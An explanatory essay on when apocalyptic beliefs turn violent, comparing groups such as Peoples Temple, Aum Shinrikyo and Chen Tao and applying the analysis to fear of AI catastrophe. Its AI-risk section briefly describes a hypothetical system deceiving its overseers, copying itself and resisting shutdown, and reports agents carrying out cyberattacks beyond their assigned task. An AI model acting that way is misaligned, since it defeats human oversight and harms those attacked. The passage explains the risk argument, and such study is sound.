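# Good and evil, enemies and targets in beliefs about coming catastrophe, with the case of AI risk

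## The claim that catastrophe belief needs an enemy to become dangerous

A catastrophe belief is a religious or secular belief that a disaster will probably soon end or transform the human world. Scholars of religion have studied such beliefs mostly in apocalyptic movements, because a few of those movements ended in killing. Psychologists have begun to measure them in whole populations. A secular version has also spread among people who build artificial intelligence (AI), some of whom think their technology could destroy humanity. Scholars who compare apocalyptic movements claim that expecting a catastrophe seldom leads to violence by itself, and that violence follows mainly when believers also divide the world into good and evil and blame people they can identify.

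The first half of the claim, that believing in a coming catastrophe is not dangerous by itself, rests on how common the belief is. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*, a summary of research led by the psychologist Matthew Billet, reports that nearly a third of 1,409 American respondents expect the world to end within their lifetime. *Single-year change in views of democracy and society* (Wintemute, Robinson and colleagues, 2024) counted only people who agreed strongly or very strongly that we are living in "the end times", and found 19.0% in 2022 and 17.5% in 2023. Even the lowest of these figures means tens of millions of American adults. Nearly all of them hurt nobody, so the belief alone cannot explain why a few become violent.

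### From expecting a disaster to attacking someone

The claim combines several beliefs that are easier to test separately: that a catastrophe is coming, that the world is divided into good and evil, that certain people are to blame, that some of those people are within reach, and that violence against them is justified. A person can hold one of these beliefs without adopting the next.

Someone can expect a catastrophe, such as an asteroid strike, without blaming anyone for it. Someone who does see a war between good and evil may think the enemy is Satan, or may fight human enemies only by spiritual means. The religious studies scholar Wessinger (2000), in *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, a comparison of seven groups, notes that many religious people hold this outlook and fight with prayer, faith and worship. Blame can also stay general. A person who holds "the elites" responsible has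 not yet identified a particular person or where that person lives. People who know exactly whom they blame, and where that person works, mostly write letters, sue, picket or vote. Criticism of AI companies is nearly always ordinary politics of this kind. People can also blame someone specific without believing in cosmic evil, as when a voter blames an oil company's directors for climate change.

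Three terms describe the dangerous turns that a belief in coming catastrophe can take. Radical dualism, Wessinger's term, is the view that good is battling evil and that people divide into "us" and "them". Demonization means presenting people as evil in nature or purpose, rather than just saying they did wrong. Target identification means moving from blaming a category to picking out particular people or places to attack.

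Survey answers about civil war, a smaller disaster, show that most people who firmly expect it do not firmly want it, though they are much more likely to approve of it than other people are. *Expectations of and perceived need for civil war in the USA* surveyed 9,385 people in 2023 and found that 5.7% agreed strongly or very strongly that civil war would come in the next few years. Of those people, 38.4% felt equally strongly that the country needed one "to set things right". Across the whole sample, 3.8% said that the country needed a civil war. That works out at under 2% among people who did not firmly expect one, so those who did were about twenty times as likely to approve. But a civil war always involves an enemy, so the survey cannot show what expecting a disaster does when there is no enemy.

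### Millennialism, catastrophic and progressive

Most of the case histories concern millennialism, which is narrower than catastrophe belief. *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (Wessinger, 2024) defines it as belief in an imminent passage to a collective salvation, on earth or in heaven, in which the faithful will be well and will escape the unpleasant limits of human life. They believe a god or other superhuman agent will bring this about, alone or with human help.

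Wessinger distinguishes two types of millennialist. Catastrophic millennialists think humanity is so corrupt that the present world must perish violently before salvation can come. Progressive millennialists think people can build the perfect society themselves if they work to a divine or superhuman plan. She coined these terms because the older ones, premillennialism and postmillennialism, apply only to Christian beliefs about whether Christ returns before or after God's kingdom exists on earth. A group may shift towards progressive hopes if it prospers, or towards expecting catastrophe if it feels persecuted.

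Some believers expect a disaster and think they can stop it, which Wessinger calls avertive apocalypticism. Members of the Church Universal and Triumphant tried to do so by chanting invocations, and the Baysiders, followers of the visionary Veronica Lueken, by praying the rosary. Wessinger also lists violence as a method. The Nazis, for example, believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless Germans killed them first. Most people who warn about AI also think the disaster can be avoided, or they would have little reason to warn. That belief gives them a motive for research, lobbying and law, and it could give a rare individual a motive for violence.

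Wessinger began to study the link between millennial beliefs and violence partly because such beliefs turned out to be involved whenever she read a news report about religion and violence. But starting from reports of violence leaves out the millennialists who never made the news. J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of new religions, reminded her several times that millennial movements are not necessarily violent, and she agrees. She now connects the violence with radical dualism, which she also finds among police and political leaders who demonize and attack believers.

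However, in an earlier account from 2000, Wessinger wrote that catastrophic millennialism "inherently possesses a dualistic worldview". If so, studying catastrophic millennialists cannot show what expecting catastrophe does without dualism. That requires studying a wider population, including people who expect a pandemic or a nuclear war to end civilization but have no view about the corruption of mankind.

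Movements that expected progress and still killed partly test whether hatred of an enemy is dangerous without a belief in catastrophe. Wessinger had assumed that progressive millennialism would be peaceful, until contributors to a book she edited applied the category to Mao's Great Leap Forward, in which about thirty million people starved, and to the Khmer Rouge, under whose rule about two million Cambodians died of hunger, overwork and execution. She finds radical dualism and conspiracy theories about enemies in revolutionary movements of both kinds, progressive and catastrophic. This suggests that hatred of an enemy can lead to deaths on a vast scale even when people expect a better world rather than the end of this one. The inference is limited because these were governments with armies, and a famine caused by bad planning is poor evidence of hatred.

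### Why some people expect a catastrophe from AI

The argument that advanced AI could kill or disempower humanity starts from the fact that AI systems increasingly help build their successors. If they come to do most of that work, their abilities may grow faster than people can understand or control, a danger that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies called real in their joint statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The argument also holds that nobody yet knows how to ensure that a system much more capable than its makers will pursue the goals they intended. A system with other goals would have reason to deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown, because people who could correct it would stand in its way. Humans might then permanently lose their power over events, and perhaps their lives, even without malice on the system's part, because it would use the land, energy and materials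 they need. In comments reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines data centres multiplying until they cover the continents. The evidence so far is more modest, such as an incident described in the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. These estimates are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so nobody can check them against past cases.

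People who believe this go on building largely because of race dynamics, in which each developer speeds up because it expects rivals to do so, even if all would prefer to go slower. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to a standard puzzle in game theory. Two laboratories would both be safer if both slowed down, but each does better by going fast whatever its rival does. If the rival slows, going fast lets the laboratory pull ahead; if the rival goes fast, slowing means falling behind while the dangerous system arrives anyway. Both therefore go fast, though both would prefer a joint slowdown. The same reasoning applies between countries, and American companies and officials fear that slowing alone would give China the lead. For this reason, the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked the United States government to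 support an international effort to develop the means of a deliberate slowdown, and did not ask any one company to stop. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), likewise says that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make the risks more acute. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the danger still depends heavily on the choices of those who build AI and the societies that govern it.

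### What "mainly when joined to" means

A claim about the combined effect of two factors needs some arithmetic, which epidemiologists have worked out for diseases with two causes. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, describes two ways to compare a joint effect with the separate ones. In an additive model, the extra cases that each factor produces are added together, while in a multiplicative model, each factor multiplies the risk that the other has already raised.

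Suppose there are four groups of a million people each, and someone counts how many in each group carry out an attack over ten years. The figures are invented.

| Group of one million people (invented figures) | Attackers if the factors add | Attackers if the factors multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Neither belief | 1 | 1 |
| Catastrophe belief only | 3 | 3 |
| Belief in an evil enemy only | 10 | 10 |
| Both beliefs | 12 | 30 |

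If the effects add, catastrophe belief brings two extra attackers per million and belief in an evil enemy brings nine, which makes 12 with the one who would have existed anyway. If the effects multiply, catastrophe belief triples the risk and an enemy raises it tenfold, so the two together raise it thirtyfold. Among people who already have an enemy, catastrophe belief therefore adds two attackers per million under the additive pattern and twenty under the multiplicative one. "Mainly when joined to" means the multiplicative pattern, or something steeper. Catastrophe belief would *need* an enemy in the strict sense if it left the count at 1 on its own while both beliefs together still produced 30. In the table's milder version, catastrophe belief has a small effect of its own.

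Under either pattern, almost every believer is harmless. Even in the cell of the table with the highest attack rate, 999,970 people out of a million attack nobody, so police watching the whole group would watch more than 33,000 peaceful people for each attacker. Among those with catastrophe belief only, 999,997 out of a million are harmless. Most people who fear AI are also peaceful, despite a few attacks by people who share that fear.

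Real groups also differ in size. If forty million people held only the catastrophe belief and one million also believed in an evil enemy, the invented rates would give 120 attackers from the larger group and 30 from the smaller. Most attackers would not believe in an evil enemy, although that belief multiplied the risk tenfold. So "dangerous" in this claim has to mean the risk per person. Testing the claim requires counting the people who held the same beliefs and did not attack, as well as the attackers.

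The choice of scale can also mislead. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that whether two factors seem to interact depends on whether one compares differences or ratios. In the right-hand column, catastrophe belief triples the risk with or without an enemy, so a researcher who looked only at ratios would report no interaction. The number of additional attacks is a better guide than the ratio for anyone who wants to prevent attacks.

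Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, gives the expectation of catastrophe itself a larger role. She argues that a sense of looming apocalypse makes people more tolerant of risk, and so readier to support or commit extreme acts, and she asks AI leaders to moderate their language. Billet's research lends her some support. UBC Psychology reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and backed more extreme action against them, while people who thought that divine forces control the end were less inclined to back prevention. But *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* lists the risks in question as economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological, and a person can want drastic measures against any of these without wanting to hurt someone. Believing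 that "humans" will cause the end also leaves open which humans, if any, deserve the blame. Abrams's examples, the Islamic State and white supremacists who hope to hasten society's collapse, had enemies as well as an apocalypse, so they belong in the bottom row of the table, where her account and Wessinger's predict the same thing. Comparing the top two rows is the better way to test one account against the other.

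Even that comparison would be incomplete if people move between the rows. Wessinger observed that when a millennial group comes into conflict with outsiders, its expectation of catastrophe and its dualism can grow together. Fear of a disaster may also lead some people to look for a culprit. In either case the two beliefs would not be independent. Counting attackers only among people who expect catastrophe but have no enemy would then understate the belief's effect, because it would leave out people who had already found an enemy because of their fear.

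## Dividing the world into good and evil

Scholars have at least three names for the belief that good is at war with evil: radical dualism, exemplary dualism and cosmic war. The differences between them matter because someone who blames a demon for the state of the world has less reason to attack people than someone who blames the government or Jews.

### Where the evil is, and who fights it

Wessinger describes the battle in radical dualism as one between "good and evil, God and Satan, us and them". Only the last pair requires human enemies. But she also writes that radical dualism identifies particular groups and individuals as enemies, expects conflict and often produces it. This makes it hard to test whether radical dualism leads to conflict. If a group counts as radically dualist only once it has chosen its enemies and is heading for a fight, the definition already includes part of the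 result. A fair test has to select groups only by whether they divide the world into good and evil sides, and then check separately whether violence occurs.

The psychologist Dick Anthony and the sociologist Thomas Robbins coined the term "exemplary dualism" for treating present-day groups or institutions as embodiments of absolute good or evil. Jim Jones, the leader of Peoples Temple, did this when he told his congregation that capitalist America was Babylon, the wicked city whose fall is described in the Book of Revelation. He was identifying evil with an existing country, including its government and newspapers. Most Christians who read about Babylon do not attach the name to anyone alive.

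The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed religious militants for his book *Terror in the Mind of God*, uses the term "cosmic war" for the way people see a worldly conflict, such as one over territory, as part of a far larger battle between good and evil. He thinks people are most likely to see a conflict this way when they believe they are defending their basic identity, cannot bear the thought of defeat, and see no way to win by ordinary means. Someone who is sure that God will win in the end may find even a hopeless attack worthwhile.

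A person can fit all of these descriptions, but the descriptions differ in who does the fighting. A radical dualist may leave it to God. An exemplary dualist may do the same, because he regards a particular government as evil but expects heaven to destroy it. Someone who believes in a cosmic war thinks that people are already fighting it on earth and that he has a part in it.

Some believers also see certain people as evil by birth. Many followers of Christian Identity, the racist religion of the Montana Freemen, believe that Jews descend from Satan and that people of colour are animals. Because nobody can change their ancestry, the people they condemn can never stop being enemies, whereas a government can reform and a possessed person can recover.

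People can hold strong moral views without dividing humanity into good and evil camps. Someone may think that factory farming is an atrocity, or that the directors of an AI company are gambling with everyone's lives, and campaign against it for years. Such a critic judges the directors by their actions and would be glad if they stopped. Nearly all criticism of AI companies is of this kind. A radical dualist, by contrast, sees an opponent's good deeds as a disguise and a friend who suggests a compromise as a traitor. One angry sentence rarely shows which outlook a speaker holds, and psychologists who measure belief in evil treat it as a matter of degree.

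### Seven groups and their enemies

Wessinger compared seven groups that expected an imminent catastrophe and found radical dualism in all of them. The groups differed in whom they considered evil and how they responded.

| Group | Division it drew | Whom it named as enemy | Who began the violence, and against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple, Guyana, 1978 | Socialist elect against capitalist "Babylon" | Defectors, hostile relatives, the press, the US government | Members shot a congressman's party, then killed their own children and themselves |
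| Branch Davidians, Texas, 1993 | God's people against "Babylon" | The United States and its allies, later the agents outside their home | In Wessinger's view, federal agents, against the Davidians |
| Aum Shinrikyo, Japan, 1988–1995 | Spirituality against materialism | Jews, Freemasons, the US and Japanese governments, and named critics | Members, against doubters, critics and finally strangers |
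| Montana Freemen, 1996 | White "Israelites" against a satanic government | The federal government, Jews | Nobody |
| Solar Temple, Switzerland, Quebec and France, 1994–1997 | A spiritual elite against a world that refused to change | Former members, critics, police | Members, against supposed enemies, wavering members and themselves |
| Heaven's Gate, California, 1997 | Students of heaven against a corrupt world | Evil space aliens | Members, against themselves only |
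| Chen Tao, Texas, 1998 | The pure against devils | Devils, and the people they possessed | Nobody |

Peoples Temple had real enemies as well as imagined ones. Neo-Nazis threatened its members, most of whom were black, and someone set fire to its San Francisco church in 1973. In 1977 about a thousand members moved to Jonestown, a farming settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Former members and worried parents, calling themselves the Concerned Relatives, sued the church, supplied stories to reporters and pressed federal agencies to investigate. One father planned to kidnap his own daughter. But the residents feared defectors most, and described a traitor as the "most dangerous person of all" because a traitor looked like one of them.

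When Congressman Leo Ryan visited in November 1978, sixteen residents left with him, including members of families who had been in the church since its early years. Gunmen from Jonestown killed Ryan, three journalists and one of the people leaving. In his last speech, Jones blamed the visit on two former members, Tim Stoen and Jeannie Mills, neither of whom was among the dead. The residents then gave poison to the children and took it themselves. In the settlement 909 people died, so most of the dead were people the group counted as good.

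The same is true of two other groups. Leaders of the Solar Temple decided that the world was refusing to enter a promised age of harmony, and that the faithful should leave for the star Sirius by dying. Before they died, they murdered people they considered enemies, along with some members whose resolve was weak. Heaven's Gate taught that wicked space aliens called Luciferians were holding back the human soul. Its members saw criticism from ordinary people as persecution but never attacked a critic. In March 1997, thirty-nine of them killed themselves, believing that a spacecraft following a comet would collect them.

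### How Aum Shinrikyo came to kill

Aum Shinrikyo began with no particular human enemy. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a nearly blind yoga teacher who claimed to be a perfectly enlightened Buddha. In 1987 he predicted a nuclear war between 1999 and 2003. He said the world could avoid it if Aum opened a centre in every country and 30,000 people became renunciants, who gave up family and property to live in its communes. Wessinger sees more hope of progress than expectation of doom in Aum's beliefs at this stage. Aum thought materialists were mistaken and meant to convert them.

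The first deaths happened inside Aum. Asahara demanded harsh exercises, and his followers forced them on reluctant members. One man died in 1988 while immersed in very cold water. Aum was about to seek legal recognition as a religion, so its leaders kept the death secret. Another member, Shuji Taguchi, became frightened and wanted to leave. Since he might have gone to the police, members strangled him in February 1989 on Asahara's orders. From then on, any outsider who looked closely at Aum could ruin it by exposing the deaths.

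Parents whose children had joined Aum and cut off contact were already complaining, and in October 1989 a weekly magazine began a hostile series on the group. The lawyer Tsutsumi Sakamoto represented the families. Aum sold Asahara's blood to followers as a drink, claiming that Kyoto University had found unique DNA in it. Sakamoto discovered that the university had done no such test, and he planned to say so. A television company let Aum members watch an unaired interview with him. In November several members entered his home at night and killed him, his wife and their fourteen-month-old son.

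Asahara justified such killings by teaching that people who rejected him were accumulating bad karma, the moral debt that determines a person's next life, and would go to hell. Killing them on his orders, he said, stopped the debt from growing and sent them to a higher world. Wessinger quotes the scholar Manabu Watanabe, who noted the paradox that Aum's enemies counted as worthy of salvation. A follower could therefore kill out of kindness, without hating the victim, as long as he believed that Asahara could see the state of a person's soul.

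Aum's more general enemies became more prominent after these murders. In 1990 Asahara and twenty-four followers ran for parliament, and all lost badly. Asahara received 1,783 votes, and the press mocked him. He then summoned about a thousand followers to a remote island and told them that Aum would no longer try to save everyone, only its own members. Reporters followed them there and asked whether they were planning mass suicide. By 1990 Asahara was also preaching that the devil ruled society outside the communes. Aum later accused the American military, the Japanese government, Freemasons and Jews, in its publications, of conspiring to destroy it. Some of these accusations appear to have been cover stories. When poison gas leaked from Aum's own laboratories, its leaders told members that American aircraft were attacking them.

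Aum also named its enemies. In 1994 and January 1995 its magazines listed fourteen people who had "sold their souls to the devil", including the emperor, the crown princess, a leading politician and Daisaku Ikeda, the head of a much larger Buddhist movement. Aum members had tried to kill Ikeda in 1993, but most of their victims were far less prominent. In June 1994 they killed seven people in the city of Matsumoto by releasing nerve gas near the homes of three judges who were about to decide a land dispute involving Aum. Between that September and the following February they attacked a journalist who had written two books against the group, an elderly car-park attendant who had sheltered defectors, and the head of the association of victims' families. All three survived. A young man whom Aum suspected of spying for the police died, as did a businessman who was hiding his sister after she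 left the group. About twenty members had disappeared for good by the end of 1994.

Nearly all these people had got in the way of something Aum wanted at the time, because they had a member's trust, knew a damaging fact or were handling a court case. On 20 March 1995 members released nerve gas on five trains of the Tokyo subway, killing twelve people and injuring more than five thousand. The police had been preparing a huge raid on Aum, and word of it had reached journalists. The worst-affected station was close to the headquarters of the national police. Wessinger concludes that the immediate purpose was to stop the raid. Aum's dualism seems to have mattered most in this attack, because the passengers had done nothing to the group. Asahara had written in 1992 that materialists would "be collected to be burned", and followers who believed him already considered almost everyone on the trains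 beyond saving.

Aum murdered Taguchi and the Sakamotos before conspiracy theories took over its publications, which counts against the idea that it first decided who was evil and then killed them. The need to hide those murders probably made the theories more attractive. Asahara's prophecies added a separate pressure. Aum had recruited only about 1,200 renunciants, and he kept moving the date of the final war closer, from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995. Aum regarded him as an infallible Buddha whose prophecies could not be wrong, so his scientists set out to produce the catastrophe he had promised. But his followers had always believed that Aum alone possessed the truth, and it is hard to see why they would have killed Taguchi at his word without that belief.

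### Dualists who did not attack

Chen Tao looked at least as alarming as several of the groups that killed. About 150 Taiwanese followers of a former professor, Hon-Ming Chen, had settled in Garland, a suburb of Dallas. The group taught in its book that devils possessed at least 85% of people in Taiwan and East Asia, that possessed people could not count as human, and that relatives who opposed the move to America were certainly possessed. Chen predicted that God would appear on television on 25 March 1998, and then in Chen's front yard on 31 March, looking exactly like Chen. Reporters came to Garland expecting a mass suicide like that of Heaven's Gate a year earlier.

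Wessinger listed ten worrying features of Chen's group and three reassuring ones. The first worries were its literal reading of the Bible, its radical dualism and its denial of most people's humanity. She also listed its expectation of nuclear war in 1999, its flight to a safe haven, its impossible goal and the crowd of reporters. The group combined belief in reincarnation with expectation of the end, which she worried might make earthly life seem less valuable, and it was small, new and wholly dependent on its prophet. Finally, Chen had staked his life on his prediction by inviting his followers to stone or crucify him if he was wrong.

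There were some reassuring signs. Members answered questions openly, and their book condemned suicide as the work of devils. Chen had also left himself a way out by saying that people should regard the later prophecy as nonsense if God failed to appear on television on the earlier date. God did not appear on either date. Chen told the crowd that God was present in all of them and offered himself for execution, but his followers declined. About half of them soon returned to Taiwan because of visa problems, and the others moved with Chen to New York State to wait for flying saucers.

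A group can divide the world into good and evil, deny that its enemies are human, count its members' own relatives among them and still hurt nobody. In the case of Chen's group, its beliefs about how to respond to evil help explain why. Chen taught that devils entered people from outside, and his followers tried to keep themselves pure and wait for God to carry them away, which did not require killing the possessed. They also believed that only 15% of Americans were possessed, so they did not think their neighbours meant them harm. Luck may also have played a part, because the Garland police consulted a scholar of religion, Lonnie Kliever, who visited the group and advised the police not to overreact.

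The Branch Davidians expected to fight in a war but not to start it. Their leader, David Koresh, taught that they would move to Israel and join the Israelis in battle against an American-led United Nations army, perhaps in 1995. Eugene Gallagher, a scholar who studied Koresh's recorded Bible lessons and his talks with negotiators, found that Koresh left it to God to begin the violence. In February 1993, federal agents investigating the group's weapons raided its home near Waco, and the Davidians took the raid for the attack foretold in scripture. Four agents and six Davidians died that day, and who fired first is still in dispute.

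A 51-day siege followed. Koresh spent many hours preaching to the FBI's negotiators, hoping to save them. In his last recorded conversation, he asked one of them to tell the armed men outside that "we love 'em". Wessinger finds that the other groups dehumanized outsiders, but she makes an exception for the Davidians for this reason. Two Bible scholars, Phillip Arnold and James Tabor, persuaded Koresh that the prophecies allowed him to surrender, and he promised to come out once he had written down his teaching. The FBI sent in tanks and tear gas before he finished. Fire destroyed the building and killed 74 people, 23 of them children. Wessinger finds no conclusive evidence that the Davidians started it, but a government special counsel concluded in 2000 that they did.

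A believer who waits for God to start the war is less dangerous than one who feels called to start it himself, but only until something happens that he can mistake for its start. An armed raid is especially easy to mistake in this way.

The Montana Freemen were armed, considered the federal government satanic, and hoped that a gunfight with its agents would set off a second American revolution. In 1996 the FBI surrounded their settlement for 81 days, and nobody died. This time the bureau consulted scholars, including Wessinger, who advised it to keep the pressure low and to offer terms that did not require the Freemen to give up their cause. The Freemen went into custody believing they were taking their fight to the federal courts. Wessinger credits the patient approach, though as one of the advisers she has some stake in its success. The Waco siege had also begun with a gunfight that killed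 four agents, while the Freemen siege had not, so the difference in outcome may not be due to tactics alone.

Many dualists never come close to a siege. When the Church Universal and Triumphant, whose members chanted to hold off disaster, was investigated in 1993, it answered questions from reporters and police openly. Someone who believes that prayer weakens the devil already has a way to fight evil, and may feel less need for weapons. Even Christian Identity has followers who leave peacefully. According to Wessinger, those who gave up its racism did so after people they had despised treated them kindly and talked to them respectfully.

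### Mass killing in the name of progress

The movements that killed millions while expecting progress seem to show that hatred of an enemy is dangerous even without fear of catastrophe. The Nazis, whom Wessinger counts among these movements, are an imperfect example, because their leaders believed in *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forged document alleging a Jewish plot to rule the world, and feared annihilation even as they hoped for progress. Wessinger concedes that the distinction between progressive and catastrophic movements tends to break down once a movement turns to revolution. The Khmer Rouge, who killed people they saw as obstacles to a communist society, are better evidence that dualism can kill without an expected catastrophe, though they too believed that hidden enemies surrounded them.

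Aum's magazine also quoted the *Protocols* at length when it declared war on the Jews in 1995. But few Jews lived in Japan, and Aum's victims were lawyers, defectors and commuters. The Nazis believed the same forgery and had a large state's police and army to act on it. The number of deaths depends heavily on such resources, which no definition of dualism includes.

### The Canadian checklist

Two weeks before the year 2000, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service completed an assessment of groups that might turn violent over the date. A journal later reprinted it as *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002). The service's analysts looked for apocalyptic beliefs, a charismatic leader with tight control over members, and clumsy action by the authorities.

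Dualism is first on their list of beliefs. They argue that it makes small social and political conflicts enormously significant, as evidence of the struggle between good and evil, and that this could provoke a violent response. Members of a dangerous group also see themselves as a persecuted elite and think the last days have already begun. They are certain of final victory, which may tempt them to start the last battle themselves. They believe they can win salvation only by taking part in the struggle, which in their eyes justifies eliminating their enemies.

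The last of these beliefs does most of the work. A group that thinks it must destroy its enemies to be saved has a motive for violence whatever else it believes, whereas Chen Tao shared the dualism and the sense of imminence but expected God to rescue it. The analysts themselves saw a large gap between hating an enemy and attacking one. They advised governments to watch for the point at which a group moves from "preoccupation with enemies" to "enemy eradication", and offered five warning signs:

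- more illegal activity, especially the purchase of weapons
- a humiliation, such as a failed prophecy or the arrest of a leader on minor charges
- a move to the countryside
- increasingly violent talk
- a struggle over the leadership

Some of these signs would have drawn attention to Aum, which was buying weapons and had been publicly humiliated in an election. But Chen was also humiliated when his prophecy failed in front of the world's press, and he responded by reinterpreting the prophecy. Many harmless communities also move to the countryside. Talking of violence and buying weapons are better signs because they are closer to the act, but for the same reason they leave less time to prevent it.

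The Canadian Security Intelligence Service wrote that Aum gassed the subway hoping to start a world war and so fulfill its prophecy, but Wessinger thinks the war was to come later. One of Aum's doctors testified that its leaders planned to fight government forces in November 1995, eight months after the subway attack. The imminent police raid explains the date and place of the attack better than the prophecy does, so a security service that studied only Aum's beliefs about the end of the world would have looked for the wrong trigger.

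### Persecution, failure and the other side's dualism

Wessinger argues that a group which expects catastrophe is likely to become violent when its members feel persecuted and also see that they are failing to reach their "ultimate concern", the religious goal that matters most to them. Dualism is not her main explanation. For the people of Jonestown, the ultimate concern was to keep their community together. About half of them were over 64 or under 20, the working adults were exhausted, and Jones was addicted to drugs. Each defection brought the end of the community closer, even if no enemy did anything. The Davidians were under far heavier attack, but every move against them seemed to prove Koresh right. She thinks this is why they did not launch an attack of their own during the siege.

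In this account, dualism works mainly by making opposition seem greater than it is. Before he left Jonestown, Ryan told Jones that his report would be mostly favourable and suggested that the settlement have more contact with the outside world. A resident attacked him with a knife while he was still talking. Residents who had divided the world into Babylon and themselves could not see that the congressman's visit had gone fairly well. Heaven's Gate faced much less opposition, but unflattering press coverage in the 1970s fed a sense of persecution that helped lead to its members' suicide more than twenty years later.

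Her comparison cannot show how much difference dualism made, because all seven groups were dualist. All seven also expected catastrophe, yet two of them hurt nobody. Something other than these beliefs must have separated those two from the rest, such as how the police acted, the leader's condition or what the group thought God required.

Wessinger also finds dualism among the opponents of such groups, including police officers trained to think in terms of good guys and bad guys, reporters, and campaigners against "cults", a word she avoids because she thinks it dehumanizes members. Tim Stoen, who had once sworn that Jones was the most compassionate man in the world, fought him with the same devotion after leaving. In her view, some of the retired police officers and soldiers who joined American militias had kept their old way of thinking but now saw the government as evil.

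These opponents can kill as well. In 1838 the governor of Missouri declared that Mormons "must be exterminated or driven from the state", and militiamen killed eighteen of them at Shoal Creek. One militiaman shot a ten-year-old boy and explained that the boy would have grown up to be a Mormon. At Waco, a visitor who had slipped into the besieged building said he heard a voice over a tank's loudspeaker ask why they did not "just kill them all", though there is only his word for this. Both examples suggest that people can see their enemies as less than human without believing any prophecy about the end of the world.

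Not every determined opponent thought this way. Marc Breault, a former Davidian, spent years trying to persuade others that Koresh was a false prophet who abused children. But he also worried about the people around Koresh, and he told federal agents that if they meant to arrest Koresh, they should lure him away from the building and use no force.

Five of the seven groups had ended in deaths, and Wessinger studied the other two because police or reporters feared that they would. Judging everyone who expects the end by these cases would be as misleading as judging everyone who fears AI by the Zizians, a small circle whose members American authorities have linked to several killings. Wessinger writes that scholars cannot reliably predict which groups will turn violent, because people remain free to choose. She adds that scholars should not declare groups safe, since Aum had surprised almost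 everyone.

The Canadian analysts cited an estimate of about 1,200 active cults worldwide, roughly 400 of which expected a catastrophe around 2000. If that estimate is roughly right, even ten violent groups would be only 2.5% of those expecting disaster. Nobody has counted how many of the 400 were radically dualist, so it is unknown whether dualist groups killed more often than the rest.

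## Seeing opponents as evil

Wessinger's seven cases cannot separate the effect of expecting a catastrophe from the effect of dividing the world into good and evil. Surveys could in principle do this, because they reach people who hold one belief without the other. Psychologists have measured how strongly people believe that some human beings are evil and tested whether this belief is associated with approval of violence. Their results depend on what it means to call someone evil, which is a much stronger charge than calling someone guilty.

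### Five ways to describe a factory owner

Suppose that a factory poisons a river and people in a village downstream fall ill. The villagers might describe the factory's owner in any of five ways:

1. She made a mistake. Her engineers told her that the waste tank was sound, and she had good reason to believe them.
2. She was careless. She cancelled inspections to save money and never asked where the waste went.
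3. She knew. She read the test results and kept the factory running because closing it would have cost too much.
4. She is evil. She wants the villagers to suffer, and if the factory closed she would find another way to hurt them.
5. She serves evil. Poisoning the river is her part in a war that she and others like her are waging against everything good.

Villagers who say she made a mistake hardly blame her. Those who say she was careless, or that she knew, blame her for something she did, and the charge that she knew could send her to prison. Demonization begins with the claim that she is evil, because that claim is about her nature and purposes as well as what she did.

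The factory owner's motive affects what could stop her. An owner who poisoned the river for money would probably stop if a court fined her heavily or someone sold her a cheap filter, but one who wanted the villagers to suffer would look for another poison. Villagers who believe she wants them to suffer therefore have little reason to bargain with her or wait for a court. If they think she serves a larger evil, they may also stop trusting the inspector who passed the factory and the reporter who printed her side of the story.

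Even harsh critics of AI companies, such as those who say the companies' heads are knowingly gambling with everyone's lives, usually claim only that these people know about the danger, as the villagers claimed about the owner. Memos and testimony can support or refute that claim. Evidence that a person wants others to suffer is much harder to find, though such people do exist.

Being angry at someone is also different from seeing them as evil. Villagers may be furious with a careless owner without thinking she is evil, and a villager convinced that she serves evil may be calm. *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice* measured people's anger at criminals and how far they dehumanized them, that is, denied them full human minds or standing. Across three studies, the correlation between anger and dehumanization ranged from 0.29 to 0.35, where 0 means no relation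 and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these figures shows that anger accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in dehumanization. Anger and disgust were much more closely related, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.80.

### Evil minds and missing minds

People who dehumanize someone often deny that the person has a full mind. *Dehumanization and mass violence*, a study of Nazi propaganda, divides mind into agency (the capacity to think in complex ways and act on purpose) and experience (the capacity to feel). The factory owner may believe that the villagers are simple people who hardly feel pain, which would make it easier for her to poison them, though she bears them no ill will and does not think they are evil. The villagers who call her evil credit her with a great deal of agency, because making an evil plan requires it.

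Not all psychologists separate demonization from dehumanization. *Experimental Evidence of Peer Gender Nonconformity Triggering Dehumanization in Children* treats comparing people to demons, insects or machines as blatant dehumanization. Demons are not human, and some believers combine the two ideas, as Chen Tao did with people it thought possessed. But a demon, unlike an insect, can plot, and this difference seems to affect which kinds of violence each comparison encourages.

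Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) found that dehumanization increases violence done for gain but not violence done for moral reasons. In their experiments, dehumanizing descriptions of strangers made participants more willing to harm them for money, but no more willing to harm them for behaving immorally. Thinking that a stranger feels little helps a person overcome sympathy and hurt him for money. But a person punishing a wrongdoer wants her to understand what she did and feel the penalty, so denying her a mind would defeat the purpose.

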